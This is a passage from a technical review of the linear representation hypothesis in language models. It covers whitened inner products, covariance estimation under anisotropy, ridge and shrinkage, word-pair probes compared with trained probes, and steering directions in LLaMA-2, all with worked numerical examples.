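The requirement of d mutually separable concepts that span the space is harder to meet, and not only because d is large. Under the strict definition, no two contrasts between languages are separable, so a mutually separable set can include at most one of them. If it includes English ⇒ French, and the other d − 1 concepts are also separable from English ⇒ Russian, then their directions must be orthogonal to both language directions. The two language directions span a plane, which leaves only d − 2 orthogonal dimensions, too few for d − 1 independent directions. The premises can therefore hold for three languages only if some other concept in the set is separable from English ⇒ French but not from English ⇒ Russian. The contrast between "the"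 and "a" might qualify, since Russian has no articles, but a similar exception would be needed for every further language and for every other concept with more than two values.

The conclusion of Theorem 3.4 can hold when its premises fail. Take a vocabulary of six words, for a king and a queen in English, French and Russian, where each word's vector is an exact sum of a sex part and a language part. The vocabulary fills three dimensions but has only two mutually separable concepts, so the theorem does not apply. Sex and language are still uncorrelated across the six words, and Σ⁻¹ makes the sex direction orthogonal to every language contrast. Under the same inner product, the three languages form an equilateral triangle, so the angle between English ⇒ French and English ⇒ Russian is 60 degrees. The orthogonality comes from exact rays and uncorrelated values across the vocabulary, and the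 full basis of separable concepts is mostly a convenience of the proof.

The theorem also assumes that a causal inner product exists. This assumption fails if two separable concepts have parallel directions, or if more than d concepts are mutually separable. Later papers tend to leave these conditions out. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* starts from the unified space, and *Concepts Whisper* (2026) describes separable concepts as "provably orthogonal" under the whitened inner product. Park and colleagues proved that they are orthogonal if a causal inner product exists, if d of them span the space, and if their values are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. None of these three conditions follows from how a language model works, so one has to measure whether two concepts in a given model are orthogonal under Σ⁻¹.

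## Estimating the covariance when token vectors are unevenly spread

Measuring angles under Σ⁻¹ requires computing Σ from a model's token vectors. These vectors usually vary a lot in a few directions and very little in many others, which is called *anisotropy*. Σ⁻¹ gives the most weight to the directions in which the vectors vary least, so small errors in Σ along those directions can greatly change the angles between concepts.

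Most research on anisotropy is about *static* word vectors or *contextual* vectors rather than token vectors. Static word vectors, such as those of word2vec, are the same in every text, as token vectors are, but they come from older systems. Contextual vectors are the internal states that a network computes for each text, and the context vector λ(x) is the last of them. Σ describes only the token vectors, so findings about the other two kinds apply to it only partly, at best.

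### A shared mean and a few strong directions

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, examined several published sets of static word vectors and found two features in all of them. First, the vectors in each set share a large common part, with a mean vector whose length is between a sixth and a half of the vectors' average length. Second, after subtracting this mean, much of what remains lies in about 8 of the 300 dimensions. The two strongest directions largely track word frequency.

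"All-but-the-Top" subtracts the mean from the word vectors and then deletes their strongest directions, about d/100 of them for d-dimensional vectors. Ordinary noise reduction deletes the weakest directions instead. The paper measures the effect using Z(c) = Σ exp(cᵀv(w)), the sum over all words w that softmax divides by, for vectors c of length 1. If the word vectors were spread evenly, Z(c) would be about the same for every c. The processing raised the ratio of the smallest Z(c) to the largest from 0.7 to 0.95 for word2vec and from 0.065 to 0.6 for GloVe.

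Cosines between the processed vectors also agreed somewhat better with human ratings of word similarity. Word2vec improved on all seven sets of ratings and GloVe on six, while GloVe's score on the seventh fell from 77.0 to 74.4. The average gain over the 14 comparisons was 1.7 points on a scale of 100. The gain on word analogies was only 0.4 points, which Mu and Viswanath attribute to the fact that subtracting one word vector from another already cancels much of what they have in common. Concept directions are also differences, so the mean affects them only through the estimate of Σ.

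Word frequency seems to have a strong direction in language models as well. Park and colleagues found that in LLaMA-2, the frequent ⇒ infrequent direction has a large dot product with the directions of many unrelated concepts, but a much smaller inner product with them under Σ⁻¹.

### Rogue dimensions in contextual vectors

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) ran sentences through three early models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, and took each word's vector at every layer. He then averaged the cosine between randomly chosen words from different contexts, which would be 0 if the vectors were isotropic, meaning they pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. The only isotropic layer was ELMo's input layer, which builds each vector from the word's spelling alone. Because nearly all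 the hidden layers were more anisotropic than the input layers, Ethayarajh suggested that high anisotropy is inherent to putting words in context, or at least a by-product of it.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the high average cosines to a few coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could compute each coordinate's share, which they did for 500,000 random pairs of words from Wikipedia in four models with 768 coordinates each. In GPT-2's last layer, the average cosine was 0.89. One coordinate contributed 76 per cent of it, and three contributed 97 per cent. In layer 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed 99.6 per cent.

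These coordinates, which Timkey and van Schijndel call *rogue dimensions*, have high variance and means far from zero. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averaged 180 and the others averaged −0.08. Without the top coordinate, cosines over the other 767 explained less than 3 per cent of the variance in the original cosines, so a cosine in that layer gives almost no information about most of the vector.

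Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the rogue dimensions, which dominate the cosine, changed the probabilities very little. A possible reason follows from the score formula. Setting coordinate i of the context vector to zero lowers the score of token y by λᵢγᵢ(y). If γᵢ(y) is nearly the same for every token, all the scores fall by nearly the same amount, and softmax cancels the change.

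By contrast, the same study found an average cosine of at most 0.13 for static vectors from word2vec and GloVe, and no coordinate supplied more than 11 per cent of it. The study's closest measurement to token vectors comes from GPT-2's input layer, because GPT-2 uses one table for both input and output, although the input layer also adds information about position. The average cosine in that layer was 0.48, but no coordinate supplied more than 5.4 per cent of it. This suggests that GPT-2's token vectors have a large shared mean but no rogue dimensions.

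In *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) disagree with Ethayarajh. Earlier results had already left room for doubt. Static word vectors are anisotropic without any context, so context cannot be the only cause. Timkey and van Schijndel also found that removing five coordinates brought the average cosine to 0.25 or less in every layer of all four models. They conclude that the anisotropy is an artefact of cosine's sensitivity to outliers, not a property of the whole space.

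In the last layer, a change of coordinates can shrink a rogue dimension until it no longer stands out, without changing the outputs, so the average cosine similarity there depends partly on the coordinates.

### Whitening step by step

*Whitening* removes the unevenness by rescaling the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. Su and colleagues proposed it in 2021 to make cosines between sentence vectors easier to interpret. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) uses the same transformation and mentions earlier uses in matching words across languages and in image search. Both papers use whitening to measure similarity better, whereas Park and colleagues derive the whitening matrix from an assumption about concepts.

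For token vectors, the procedure has five steps:

1. Average the V token vectors to get the mean μ, and subtract μ from each vector.
2. Form the covariance matrix Σ = (1/V) Σ_y (γ(y) − μ)(γ(y) − μ)ᵀ.
3. Find the *eigenvectors* of Σ, which are d directions at right angles to one another along which the vectors vary without correlation, and the *eigenvalues*, which are the variances along them. This gives Σ = USUᵀ, where the columns of U are the eigenvectors and S has the eigenvalues on its diagonal.
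4. Form Σ^(−1/2) = US^(−1/2)Uᵀ, which divides each vector's component along an eigenvector by the standard deviation in that direction. Multiply token vectors and concept directions by it, and multiply context vectors by Σ^(1/2).
5. Check the result. The covariance of the new token vectors should be the identity matrix, the dot product of two new concept directions should equal γ_WᵀΣ⁻¹γ_Z, and the next-token probabilities should be the same as before.

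The covariance check in step 5 succeeds for any table of vectors, even a random one, so it can catch a mistake in the code but cannot show that the geometry means anything.

In the four-word example, with "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (2, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (3, 1), the eigenvalues of Σ are 1.31 and 0.19. The matrix Σ^(−1/2) has rows (0.95, −0.32) and (−0.32, 2.21). It takes the sex direction (2, 0) to (1.90, −0.63) and the language direction (1, 1) to (0.63, 1.90). Both new vectors have length 2, and their dot product is 0.

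The version for sentence vectors leaves out the last Uᵀ, which only rotates the result, so all cosines stay the same. It can also keep just some of the new coordinates. According to *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026), which uses whitening to choose training examples, the shorter vectors improve retrieval in many cases and take less storage. If the method keeps the coordinates with the largest original variance, it discards the directions with the least variance, whereas All-but-the-Top discards those with the most. Either choice is risky for a concept, because any part of its direction that lies in the discarded dimensions is lost.

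### How small eigenvalues amplify noise

The *condition number* of the covariance matrix Σ is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. Suppose that token vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 0.01, so that the condition number is 10,000. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10 and multiplies the second by 10. Suppose a concept's true direction is (10, 0) and the word pairs give an estimate of (10, 0.1). The two are about half a degree apart before whitening. Whitening maps them to (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart.

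The steering direction has the same problem. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns the true direction into (0.1, 0) and the estimate into (0.1, 10). Tokens differ so little in the second coordinate that an entry of 10 there changes their scores about as much as an entry of 0.1 does in the first. Half of this steering vector's typical effect would therefore come from the error.

Averaging over more pairs reduces the error. If each pair has an independent error of about 0.1 in the second coordinate, the average of 25 pairs has an error of about 0.02, and the angle after whitening falls from 45 degrees to 11. Many of the concept lists for LLaMA-2 have fewer than 25 pairs.

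Real token tables have condition numbers in this range or well above it. *Concepts Whisper* lists them for 18 open models, and the lowest is about 2,600, for the smallest Qwen3 model. Llama-3.1-8B has about 27,000, the two Gemma 2 models about 160,000 and Mistral-7B about 284,000, so Mistral's standard deviation in the strongest direction is more than 500 times that in the weakest. *Concepts Whisper* computes Σ without subtracting the mean, which can inflate the largest eigenvalue, so the condition numbers for a centred Σ may be lower.

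Chance alone would not spread the token vectors this unevenly. If Mistral-7B's 32,000 token vectors were random draws from a 4,096-dimensional distribution with equal variance in every direction, their covariance matrix would have a condition number of about 4.5, according to random-matrix theory.

A condition number depends only on the largest and smallest eigenvalues, so the shares of variance are also useful. In eight of the models, the tenth of directions with the most variance accounts for 26 to 40 per cent of the total, and the tenth with the least accounts for 1.5 to 2.6 per cent. Whitening gives every tenth an equal share, which raises the weight of the lowest tenth about four to seven times. Rounding adds further error, because 32-bit arithmetic is accurate to about 6 parts in 100 million and a condition number of 284,000 can magnify that to almost 2 per cent. Computing Σ and its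 inverse in 64-bit arithmetic avoids this with little extra computation.

### Which tokens to count, and how

Estimating Σ involves several choices, the first being whether to subtract the mean. Park and colleagues do, while *Concepts Whisper* uses the uncentred matrix Σ + μμᵀ and reports that centring made little difference to its results. Theory favours subtracting it, because adding the same vector to every token vector changes μμᵀ but not Σ or the softmax output. In the four-word example, the uncentred matrix gives sex and language a cosine of −0.5, but subtracting (1.5, 0.5) from all four vectors changes this to 0. The effect is usually smaller in thousands of dimensions, because μμᵀ changes the inner product of two directions only if both have a nonzero inner product with the mean under Σ⁻¹.

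Choosing how to weight the tokens is harder. Park and colleagues count every vocabulary item once, in line with their assumption about randomly drawn words, but this gives "the" the same weight as a fragment that the model hardly ever uses. Weighting each token by its frequency avoids this but concentrates the weight on a few tokens. Under Zipf's law, a common approximation in which the r-th most frequent token has a frequency proportional to 1/r, the 100 most frequent tokens out of 32,000 would have 47 per cent of the weight. Those 100 vectors span at most 100 of LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions. Σ would then depend heavily on function words and punctuation, leaving little weight for estimating most other directions.

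Researchers may use only part of the vocabulary because a multilingual model's tokens include computer code and many scripts unrelated to the concepts under study. By default, *Concepts Whisper* uses the tokens of the languages it compares. But the token vectors in the subset must vary in every direction for Σ to have an inverse. Using only "king" and "queen" in the four-word example would leave no variance along the language direction, so Σ would have no inverse. In LLaMA-2, Σ also has no inverse for any subset of fewer than 4,097 tokens. The mix of words in the subset also affects the angles, as removing "reine" from the four-word example showed.

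Estimating the covariance also requires deciding how to treat rarely trained tokens. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, described each token's position relative to its nearest neighbours and compared these descriptions across models of the same family. Most tokens matched closely, but some did not match at all. They suggest that the unmatched tokens, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", are in the vocabulary but not in the training data, and that their vectors are probably still the random numbers the model started with. Many other tokens get only a little training. About 90 per cent of the two trillion tokens in LLaMA-2's training data were English, so tokens used mainly in other languages appeared far less often.

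The effect of untrained tokens on Σ is easy to work out. Suppose that a share f of the vocabulary has random vectors with variance s² in every coordinate, and that the trained tokens have covariance Σ₁. Then

Σ = (1 − f)Σ₁ + fs²I + f(1 − f)δδᵀ

where δ is the difference between the means of the two groups. The middle term adds the same variance in every direction, which raises the small eigenvalues and makes Σ easier to invert. The last term adds variance along δ, a direction that only separates trained from untrained tokens. This term may be large in practice, because training pushes the output vector of an absent token away from the context vectors for as long as the model gives that token some probability. Absent tokens could therefore end up together, far from the rest. Leaving them out removes both terms, and the smallest eigenvalues may then fall.

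Finally, Llama 3 models with 8 billion or more parameters have separate input and output tables, and only the output table contains the token vectors that determine Σ. Lee, Weber and colleagues computed the cosines between 20,000 tokens in each model and correlated them across models. In the larger Llama 3 models, the cosines in the output table agreed closely with those of the other models in the family, but the cosines in the input table did not. The cosines of a base model and its instruction-tuned version were almost perfectly correlated, so Σ probably changes little during instruction tuning.

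This agreement is also evidence that training reproduces some Euclidean cosines across models of different sizes, although Gemma 2 models agreed much less with one another. Some models, including Gemma, use the same table for embedding and unembedding, so Σ comes from that shared table. Centring or whitening it is then only a way to analyse the output layer, because changing the table in the model itself would also change the input vectors.

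### Ridge and shrinkage

The usual way to limit noise in the weak directions is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix, called a *ridge*, to Σ before inverting it. In the example with variances of 100 and 0.01, adding 1 to both lowers the condition number from 10,000 to 100, and the angle between the true direction and its estimate falls from 45 degrees to about 6. As the ridge grows very large, the inner product approaches a scaled dot product, so a ridge is a compromise between the dot product and full whitening.

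Adding a ridge to the covariance can make concepts that are exactly orthogonal under Σ⁻¹ no longer orthogonal. For the four words, a ridge of 0.25, which doubles the smaller of the covariance's two diagonal entries, changes the cosine between sex and language from 0 to 0.29. The result also depends on the coordinates, as it does when Park, Nief and colleagues add a multiple of the identity matrix to their covariance.

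The effect of a ridge depends on the scale of the token vectors. *Concepts Whisper* uses a ridge of 0.1 for all its models. If the entries of one table are a tenth the size of another's, its eigenvalues are a hundredth the size, and the same ridge has 100 times the relative effect. *Shrinkage* avoids this by replacing Σ with (1 − ρ)Σ + ρvI, where v is the average eigenvalue and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. For variances of 100 and 0.01, ρ = 0.01 gives a condition number of about 195, and multiplying all the vectors by a constant doesn't change it. The result still depends on the coordinates in other ways.

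Park and colleagues' formula has no ridge. One argument for adding a small one is that it would suppress mostly noise, because concept differences between token vectors lie more in the high-variance directions than random token differences do, at least in the four models where *Concepts Whisper* tested this. The argument doesn't apply to the part of a concept that lies in low-variance directions, so the safest practice is to repeat the analysis with several ridges, including none, and to treat a right angle that appears at only one setting as weak evidence.

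### Milder remedies

Centring, dropping the worst dimensions and standardising each coordinate all change the vectors less than whitening does. Timkey and van Schijndel compared remedies of this kind, but not full whitening, on contextual vectors. They tested how well cosines agreed with human ratings for 4,577 word pairs. Standardising, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, worked best and improved agreement almost everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Subtracting the mean alone did little for the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also have very high variance. Deleting the seven strongest directions, as Mu and Viswanath recommend, didn't help much in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Replacing each vector's entries with their ranks helped in every layer, but often less than the best alternatives.

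These tests score the similarity of words, while a causal inner product is about the angle between differences of token vectors. For that purpose it matters which changes of coordinates leave the angle alone:

| Method | Changes of coordinates that leave its cosines between concepts the same | Cosine of sex and language for the four words |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product, with or without centring | Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling | 0.71 |
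| Dropping the coordinate with the highest variance | Uniform scaling | None, because the sex step becomes zero |
| Deleting the strongest directions | Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling | −1, because only one dimension is left |
| Standardising each coordinate | Separate rescaling of each coordinate | 0.41 |
| Whitening with a fixed ridge of 0.25 | Rotations and reflections | 0.29 |
| Whitening | Any invertible linear map | 0 |

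The two methods that remove dimensions look worse on the four words than they would in a space with thousands of dimensions, where removing a few leaves almost everything in place. But both can erase a concept that lies in the dimensions they remove.

Standardising is the same as whitening when the coordinates are uncorrelated, as in the example with variances of 100 and 0.01. Rotating those vectors by 45 degrees gives both coordinates a variance of about 50 and a correlation of 0.9998. Standardising then divides both by the same number, so it changes no angles, even though the rotation doesn't change the model's outputs.

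Standardising can be partly defended because it removes the effect of rescaling each coordinate separately, which the learned gains in LLaMA models allow. It doesn't remove correlations between coordinates, so the angle between sex and language on the four words is 66 degrees instead of 90.

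## Reading a concept from a context vector

A concept's direction among the token vectors, γ_W, is enough to measure how strongly a context vector favours one value of the concept. The measurement does not require Σ, which is difficult to estimate. Park and colleagues prove this in Theorem 2.2, so a linear probe can be built from a list of word pairs without labelled texts.

### From word pairs to a probe

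Take a counterfactual pair for the concept W, such as Y(0) = "king" and Y(1) = "queen", and suppose that the next word is one of the two. The theorem says that for every context vector λ

logit P(Y = Y(1) | Y is Y(0) or Y(1), λ) = αλᵀγ_W

The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). The number α is positive and depends on the pair but not on the text.

If the next word must be one of the two, their probabilities add up to 1, so the logit is the logarithm of their ratio. Ruling out all other words divides both probabilities by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change. The logit therefore equals the ordinary log-odds, λᵀ(γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0))). By the definition of γ_W, the difference in brackets is αγ_W, and substituting it proves the theorem.

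In the example with "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", the sex direction is (2, 0). For the context vector (0.5, 1), λᵀγ_W is 1, so "queen" is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as "king", and "reine" is 2.7 times as likely as "roi". If the step from "actor" to "actress" were (4, 0), α would be 2 for that pair, and the same context vector would make "actress" 7.4 times as likely as "actor". The direction is the same for every pair, but the strength of the preference depends on α.

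Differences between real word pairs scatter, so researchers use their average, γ̃_W. Multiplying it by a context vector gives

λ(x)ᵀγ̃_W = (1/n) Σᵢ log [P(yᵢ(1) | x) / P(yᵢ(0) | x)]

The probe's reading is exactly the average log-odds over the list of pairs, whether or not the pairs' difference vectors are parallel. Anyone who can see the model's probabilities for those words can compute it without the vectors. Σ enters only when Park and colleagues rescale the direction to length 1, which changes the units of the reading but not its sign.

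### Where Σ does not belong

γ_WᵀΣ⁻¹γ_Z is the right way to compare two concepts, but γ_WᵀΣ⁻¹λ is the wrong way to compare a concept with a text. Projecting a context vector onto the steering direction, Σ⁻¹γ_W, is wrong too, because it gives the same expression. For the four words, γ_WᵀΣ⁻¹ is (2, −2), and its product with (0.5, 1) is −1, which would mean that "king" is more likely than "queen". The true log-odds are +1. In the equivalent coordinates where the four words form a rectangle, the same formula gives +1, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

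Each combination of vectors has its own product that stays the same in all equivalent coordinates:

| Vectors | Product |
|---|---|
| Two token differences, u and v | uᵀΣ⁻¹v |
| Two context differences, s and t | sᵀΣt |
| A context vector λ and a token difference u | λᵀu |

Multiplying both the context and unembedding vectors by Σ^(−1/2) when whitening leads to the same mistake. Multiplying the context vectors by Σ^(1/2) instead keeps the dot product equal to λᵀγ_W.

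Taking a cosine after correct whitening is a subtler error. The cosine divides by the length of the whitened context vector, √(λᵀΣλ), which is the standard deviation of the model's scores for all tokens after that text. This keeps the sign of the reading but not its size. The context vectors (0.5, 1) and (1, 2) both have a cosine of 0.55 with the sex direction, although "queen" is 2.7 times as likely as "king" after the first and 7.4 times as likely after the second. The cosine is the correlation, across the vocabulary, between a token's score after the text and its score on the concept, so it can't replace the log-odds.

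### French and Spanish passages

Park and colleagues tested the theorem on LLaMA-2-7B with the concept French ⇒ Spanish. They built γ_W from 35 word pairs, such as "année" and "año", and collected 218 passages from French Wikipedia and 214 from Spanish Wikipedia. They then computed γ_Wᵀλ(x) for each passage. If γ_W works as a probe, this value should be negative for the French passages and positive for the Spanish ones.

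The histograms for the two languages separated as predicted, but the male ⇒ female direction did not separate them. The results are plots without an error rate, so they don't show how γ_W compares with another probe on the same passages.

The main text describes the passages as random, but the appendix says that each one ends just before a word from a chosen translation pair, such as "musique" and "música". The experiment therefore stays close to the theorem's assumption that one of the two words comes next. It doesn't show how well γ_W identifies the language at an arbitrary point in a text, such as before a comma or a year.

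In the appendix, Park and colleagues repeat the measurement with all 27 directions on the French and Spanish passages, and again on 209 English and 231 French ones. On the French and Spanish passages, the readings for French ⇒ Spanish run from about −0.4 to 0.4, while those for pronoun ⇒ possessive stay within about 0.05 of zero. The readings for capitalisation also range widely, up to about 0.4, but this doesn't imply that they separate French from Spanish, because any text can reach a point where a capital letter is likely. On the English and French passages, the readings for French ⇒ Spanish run from about −0.3 to 0, as expected when none of the passages is Spanish. Marinov and colleagues found a similar difference between language directions and male ⇒ female in Qwen3-4B.

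The male ⇒ female result depends on the passages as well as the geometry. If the French passages had been mostly about men and the Spanish ones mostly about women, a perfect probe for sex would have separated them too.

### The next word and the text around it

The theorem is about which of two words comes next, which often, but not always, matches a property of the text. For example, a French article might stop just before giving the Spanish word for "année". The next word is Spanish, so a correct reading on French ⇒ Spanish would be positive, but a probe for the language of the whole article should indicate French.

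The reading also loses its meaning when neither word is likely. Suppose that after "Long live the", a model gives "queen" a probability of 40 per cent and "king" 10 per cent. The log-odds are log 4 ≈ 1.4. After "The capital of France is", it might give them probabilities of four in a billion and one in a billion. The log-odds are again 1.4, although the sentence has nothing to do with monarchs or sex. Training hardly constrains the ratio between such small probabilities, because it corrects a wrong word's score in proportion to the probability the model gave that word.

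A simple safeguard is to compute the combined probability of the words in the list and discard the reading if it is very small. When the concept is a language, the list has to be long, since any 35 French words are only a small part of what could come next.

Averaging over many pairs causes a related problem because it gives likely and unlikely words the same weight. Suppose a list has 11 pairs, and after some text the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are 2, while those of each other pair are −0.5. The average is −0.27, so the probe indicates a male word even though "queen" is 7.4 times as likely as "king". If the differences were exactly parallel, all 11 log-odds, and therefore their average, would have the same sign. Language may be easier to read this way than sex, because a French passage raises the scores of French words in general, including those that don't fit the sentence.

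A reading of zero means that the average odds are even, which is not always the right boundary between two kinds of text. If "king" is more common than "queen" in the training data, a neutral context will usually give a negative reading. In a frequent ⇒ infrequent pair, the infrequent word will be less likely in almost every context. A trained probe has a constant b that can correct for this. Classifying texts with γ_W can use a threshold in the same way, but choosing it requires a few labelled texts.

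### Word-built and trained probes

The usual alternative is to fit a probe to labelled texts by logistic regression. Park and colleagues argue that such a probe can pick up concepts that are merely correlated with the target. If French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could learn to rely on signs that a text is about a man. γ_W could not pick up this correlation because it is calculated only from word pairs. Park and colleagues call γ_W "an ideal probing representation".

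A linear probe trained to detect French can also pick up gender if the two are correlated in its training texts. Suppose the first coordinate of a context vector measures how female the next word is likely to be and the second how French. If all the English training texts are at (1, −1) and all the French ones are at (−1, 1), the line that separates them by the widest margin has weights (−1, 1). The probe then gives a French text about a woman, at (1.5, 1), a score of −0.5 and classifies it as English. The direction for French built from words, (0, 1), gives the same text a score of 1, which correctly classifies it as French.

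Correlation alone does not cause the error. Suppose the labels record which word of a counterfactual pair came next, the model's probabilities are accurate, and the context vectors vary in every direction. The true log-odds are then αλᵀγ_W by the theorem, so with enough texts logistic regression converges to αγ_W, even if French texts are mostly about men. The weights are wrong when the labels describe the whole text, or when there are too few texts to tell the two concepts apart.

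Probes are usually trained on too few texts. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can almost always separate 432 vectors perfectly, whatever their labels, so a probe fitted to the French and Spanish passages would probably separate them even if the labels were shuffled at random. The same problem appears in *Probing the Probes* (2025), a study of methods for finding concept directions in neural networks. Logistic regression classified every training example correctly for all 148 concepts, and the study does not treat the resulting directions as the true ones. Trained probes therefore need separate test texts. γ_W has no weights fitted to passages, so it can't overfit to them, although it can inherit flaws from its word list.

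Researchers often limit overfitting by penalizing the squared size of a probe's weights. Yao and colleagues point out that this makes the probe depend on the coordinates, so the same procedure can produce different probes for two models with identical outputs.

Trained probes still work better in several situations. They can learn properties that have no single-token pairs, such as truthfulness, and can read hidden layers, which the theorem doesn't cover. They also tend to detect weak signals better than averages do. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared logistic regression with the difference between the average internal vectors of two groups of texts. It measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. With 400 training examples and 2,048 to 2,560 dimensions, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out texts in 67 per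 cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for the difference of averages.

The gap was small for most concepts. Linear discriminant analysis, another trained method, gained 0.002 over the averages in the 54 easiest cases but 0.117 in the 22 hardest. For threat severity, causation and authorisation, logistic regression did at least as well as usual, while the averages did worse. These averages come from texts, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about γ_W, but it suggests that a mean can miss a concept that a fitted probe would find.

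*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison with a word pair. It uses 80 questions about cause and effect in which the prompt contradicts common sense, for example by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer. For eight instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and DeepSeek families, Ding and Zhang checked whether "Yes" or "No" was the more likely next word, which is equivalent to taking the sign of λᵀ(γ(Yes) − γ(No)). The more likely word agreed with the prompt in 35.0 to 52.5 per cent of cases. A logistic-regression probe, fitted to questions that agree with common sense, found the right answer in at least 96.9 per cent.

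Much of this gap could come from the difference in layers, since the probe used whichever layer worked best on the common-sense questions, while the word pair used the last. To test this, Ding and Zhang also applied the output layer to the internal vectors from the probe's layer, a technique called the logit lens. It scored only 50.0 to 58.3 per cent. This makes it less likely that the difference in layers explains the gap, though the output layer is suited to vectors from the last layer and may work poorly on earlier ones.

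When Ding and Zhang trained the probe on one wording of the questions and tested it on another, its average accuracy fell to 67.2 per cent. They also acknowledge that the original labels were partly confounded with question format, which may have helped the probe.

The word pair correctly gave the relative odds of the two answers, consistent with the theorem, but it failed to measure what the evidence in the prompt supported. The choice of words also mattered. When Ding and Zhang asked Qwen2.5-7B a plain yes-or-no question about cause, 26.3 per cent of its answers were right. When they asked it to choose between the two causal directions, labelled A and B, accuracy rose to 98.8 per cent.

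## Changing the output with a steering direction

A probe only reads a context vector. To change the next word, a researcher has to add something to that vector, and Theorem 2.5 of Park and colleagues describes the effect of adding a steering direction. Let λ_W be the steering direction of a concept W, and let Z be any concept causally separable from W. For every context vector λ and every number c,

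P(Y = Y(W,1) | Y is Y(W,0) or Y(W,1), λ + cλ_W) does not depend on c

P(Y = Y(1,Z) | Y is Y(0,Z) or Y(1,Z), λ + cλ_W) increases with c

If W is male ⇒ female and Z is English ⇒ French, adding more of λ_W raises the odds of "queen" against "king" and of "reine" against "roi". It doesn't change the odds of "roi" against "king" or of "reine" against "queen".

The proof takes the log-odds formula and puts λ + cλ_W in place of λ. The logits of the two probabilities become

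α(λ + cλ_W)ᵀγ_Z = αλᵀγ_Z + αc·λ_Wᵀγ_Z

α′(λ + cλ_W)ᵀγ_W = α′λᵀγ_W + α′c·λ_Wᵀγ_W

with α and α′ positive. By Lemma 2.4, λ_Wᵀγ_Z is zero, so c drops out of the upper line. The lemma also makes λ_Wᵀγ_W positive, so the lower line rises with c. In his talk, Veitch called the result "pretty immediate", a consequence of softmax.

In practice, Park and colleagues compute λ_W from the word pairs:

λ_W = Σ⁻¹γ_W

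They then replace λ(x) by λ(x) + αλ_W, where α now stands for the strength of the intervention.

For "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (2, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (3, 1), the recipe turns the sex direction (2, 0) into (2, −2). Starting from the context vector (0.5, 1), adding either vector raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 4:

| Vector added | king | queen | roi | reine | French words together | Change in log-odds of "roi" against "king" |
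|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5% | 13% | 22% | 60% | 82% | – |
| (2, −2) | 0.1% | 18% | 0.5% | 81% | 82% | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0.02% | 3% | 0.6% | 96% | 97% | +2 |

The steering direction moves probability from male to female words within each language. The raw difference also shifts the output between languages, by half as much as it shifts it between male and female words.

### From "king" to "queen" in LLaMA-2

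Park and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-2-7B with the words "king", "queen", "King" and "Queen", which differ in sex and capitalisation. GPT-4 wrote sentence openings that "king" should complete, such as "Arthur was a legendary" and "He sat on the throne, the". The researchers kept the 15 openings after which "king" was the model's most likely next word. They added each of the 27 steering directions to the context vectors of these openings, at strengths from 0 to 0.4, and tracked the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and of "King" against "king".

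The male ⇒ female direction raised the log-odds of "queen" and left those of "King" almost unchanged. The lower ⇒ upper direction raised the log-odds of "King" with almost no change to "queen", and the French ⇒ Spanish direction had little effect on either.

A strength of 0.4 sounds small, and for most of the vocabulary it is. Because γ_W has length 1 under the causal inner product, the variance of λ_Wᵀγ over the vocabulary is γ_WᵀΣ⁻¹γ_W = 1. A step of 0.4 therefore changes the tokens' scores with a standard deviation of exactly 0.4, which multiplies a typical token's odds by about 1.5 or divides them by as much. Words that differ in sex move much further. The table follows each word's rank among the model's next words after "Long live the", with a dash where the word is outside the top five:

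| Next word | α = 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1 | 3 | 5 | – | – |
| King | 2 | 4 | – | – | – |
| queen | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Queen | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| lady | – | – | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| woman | – | – | – | 4 | 4 |
| women | – | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| _ | 5 | 5 | 3 | – | – |

"Queen" overtakes "king", as intended, but the table departs from the theory in two ways. Before any steering, "king" ranks above "King" while "Queen" ranks above "queen". If both capitalisation steps lay on one ray, the same context vector would rank either both capitalised forms above their lowercase forms or neither, so the four vectors don't exactly satisfy the theorem's premises. Steering sex also shifted capitalisation slightly. "Queen" ranks above "queen" at 0.1 but below it from 0.2 onwards, because the two were close enough for a small shift to reverse their order.

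### Fifteen contexts, one number

The change in log-odds between any two tokens y₀ and y₁ is

αλ_Wᵀ(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)) = αγ_WᵀΣ⁻¹(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀))

This is α times the causal inner product of the concept direction and the difference between the two token vectors, so it does not depend on the text x. For "queen" against "king", all 15 contexts therefore shift by the same amount, and the 15 arrows in each of Park and colleagues' plots differ only in where they start. Someone with the output matrix could calculate the arrows' length and direction without running the model.

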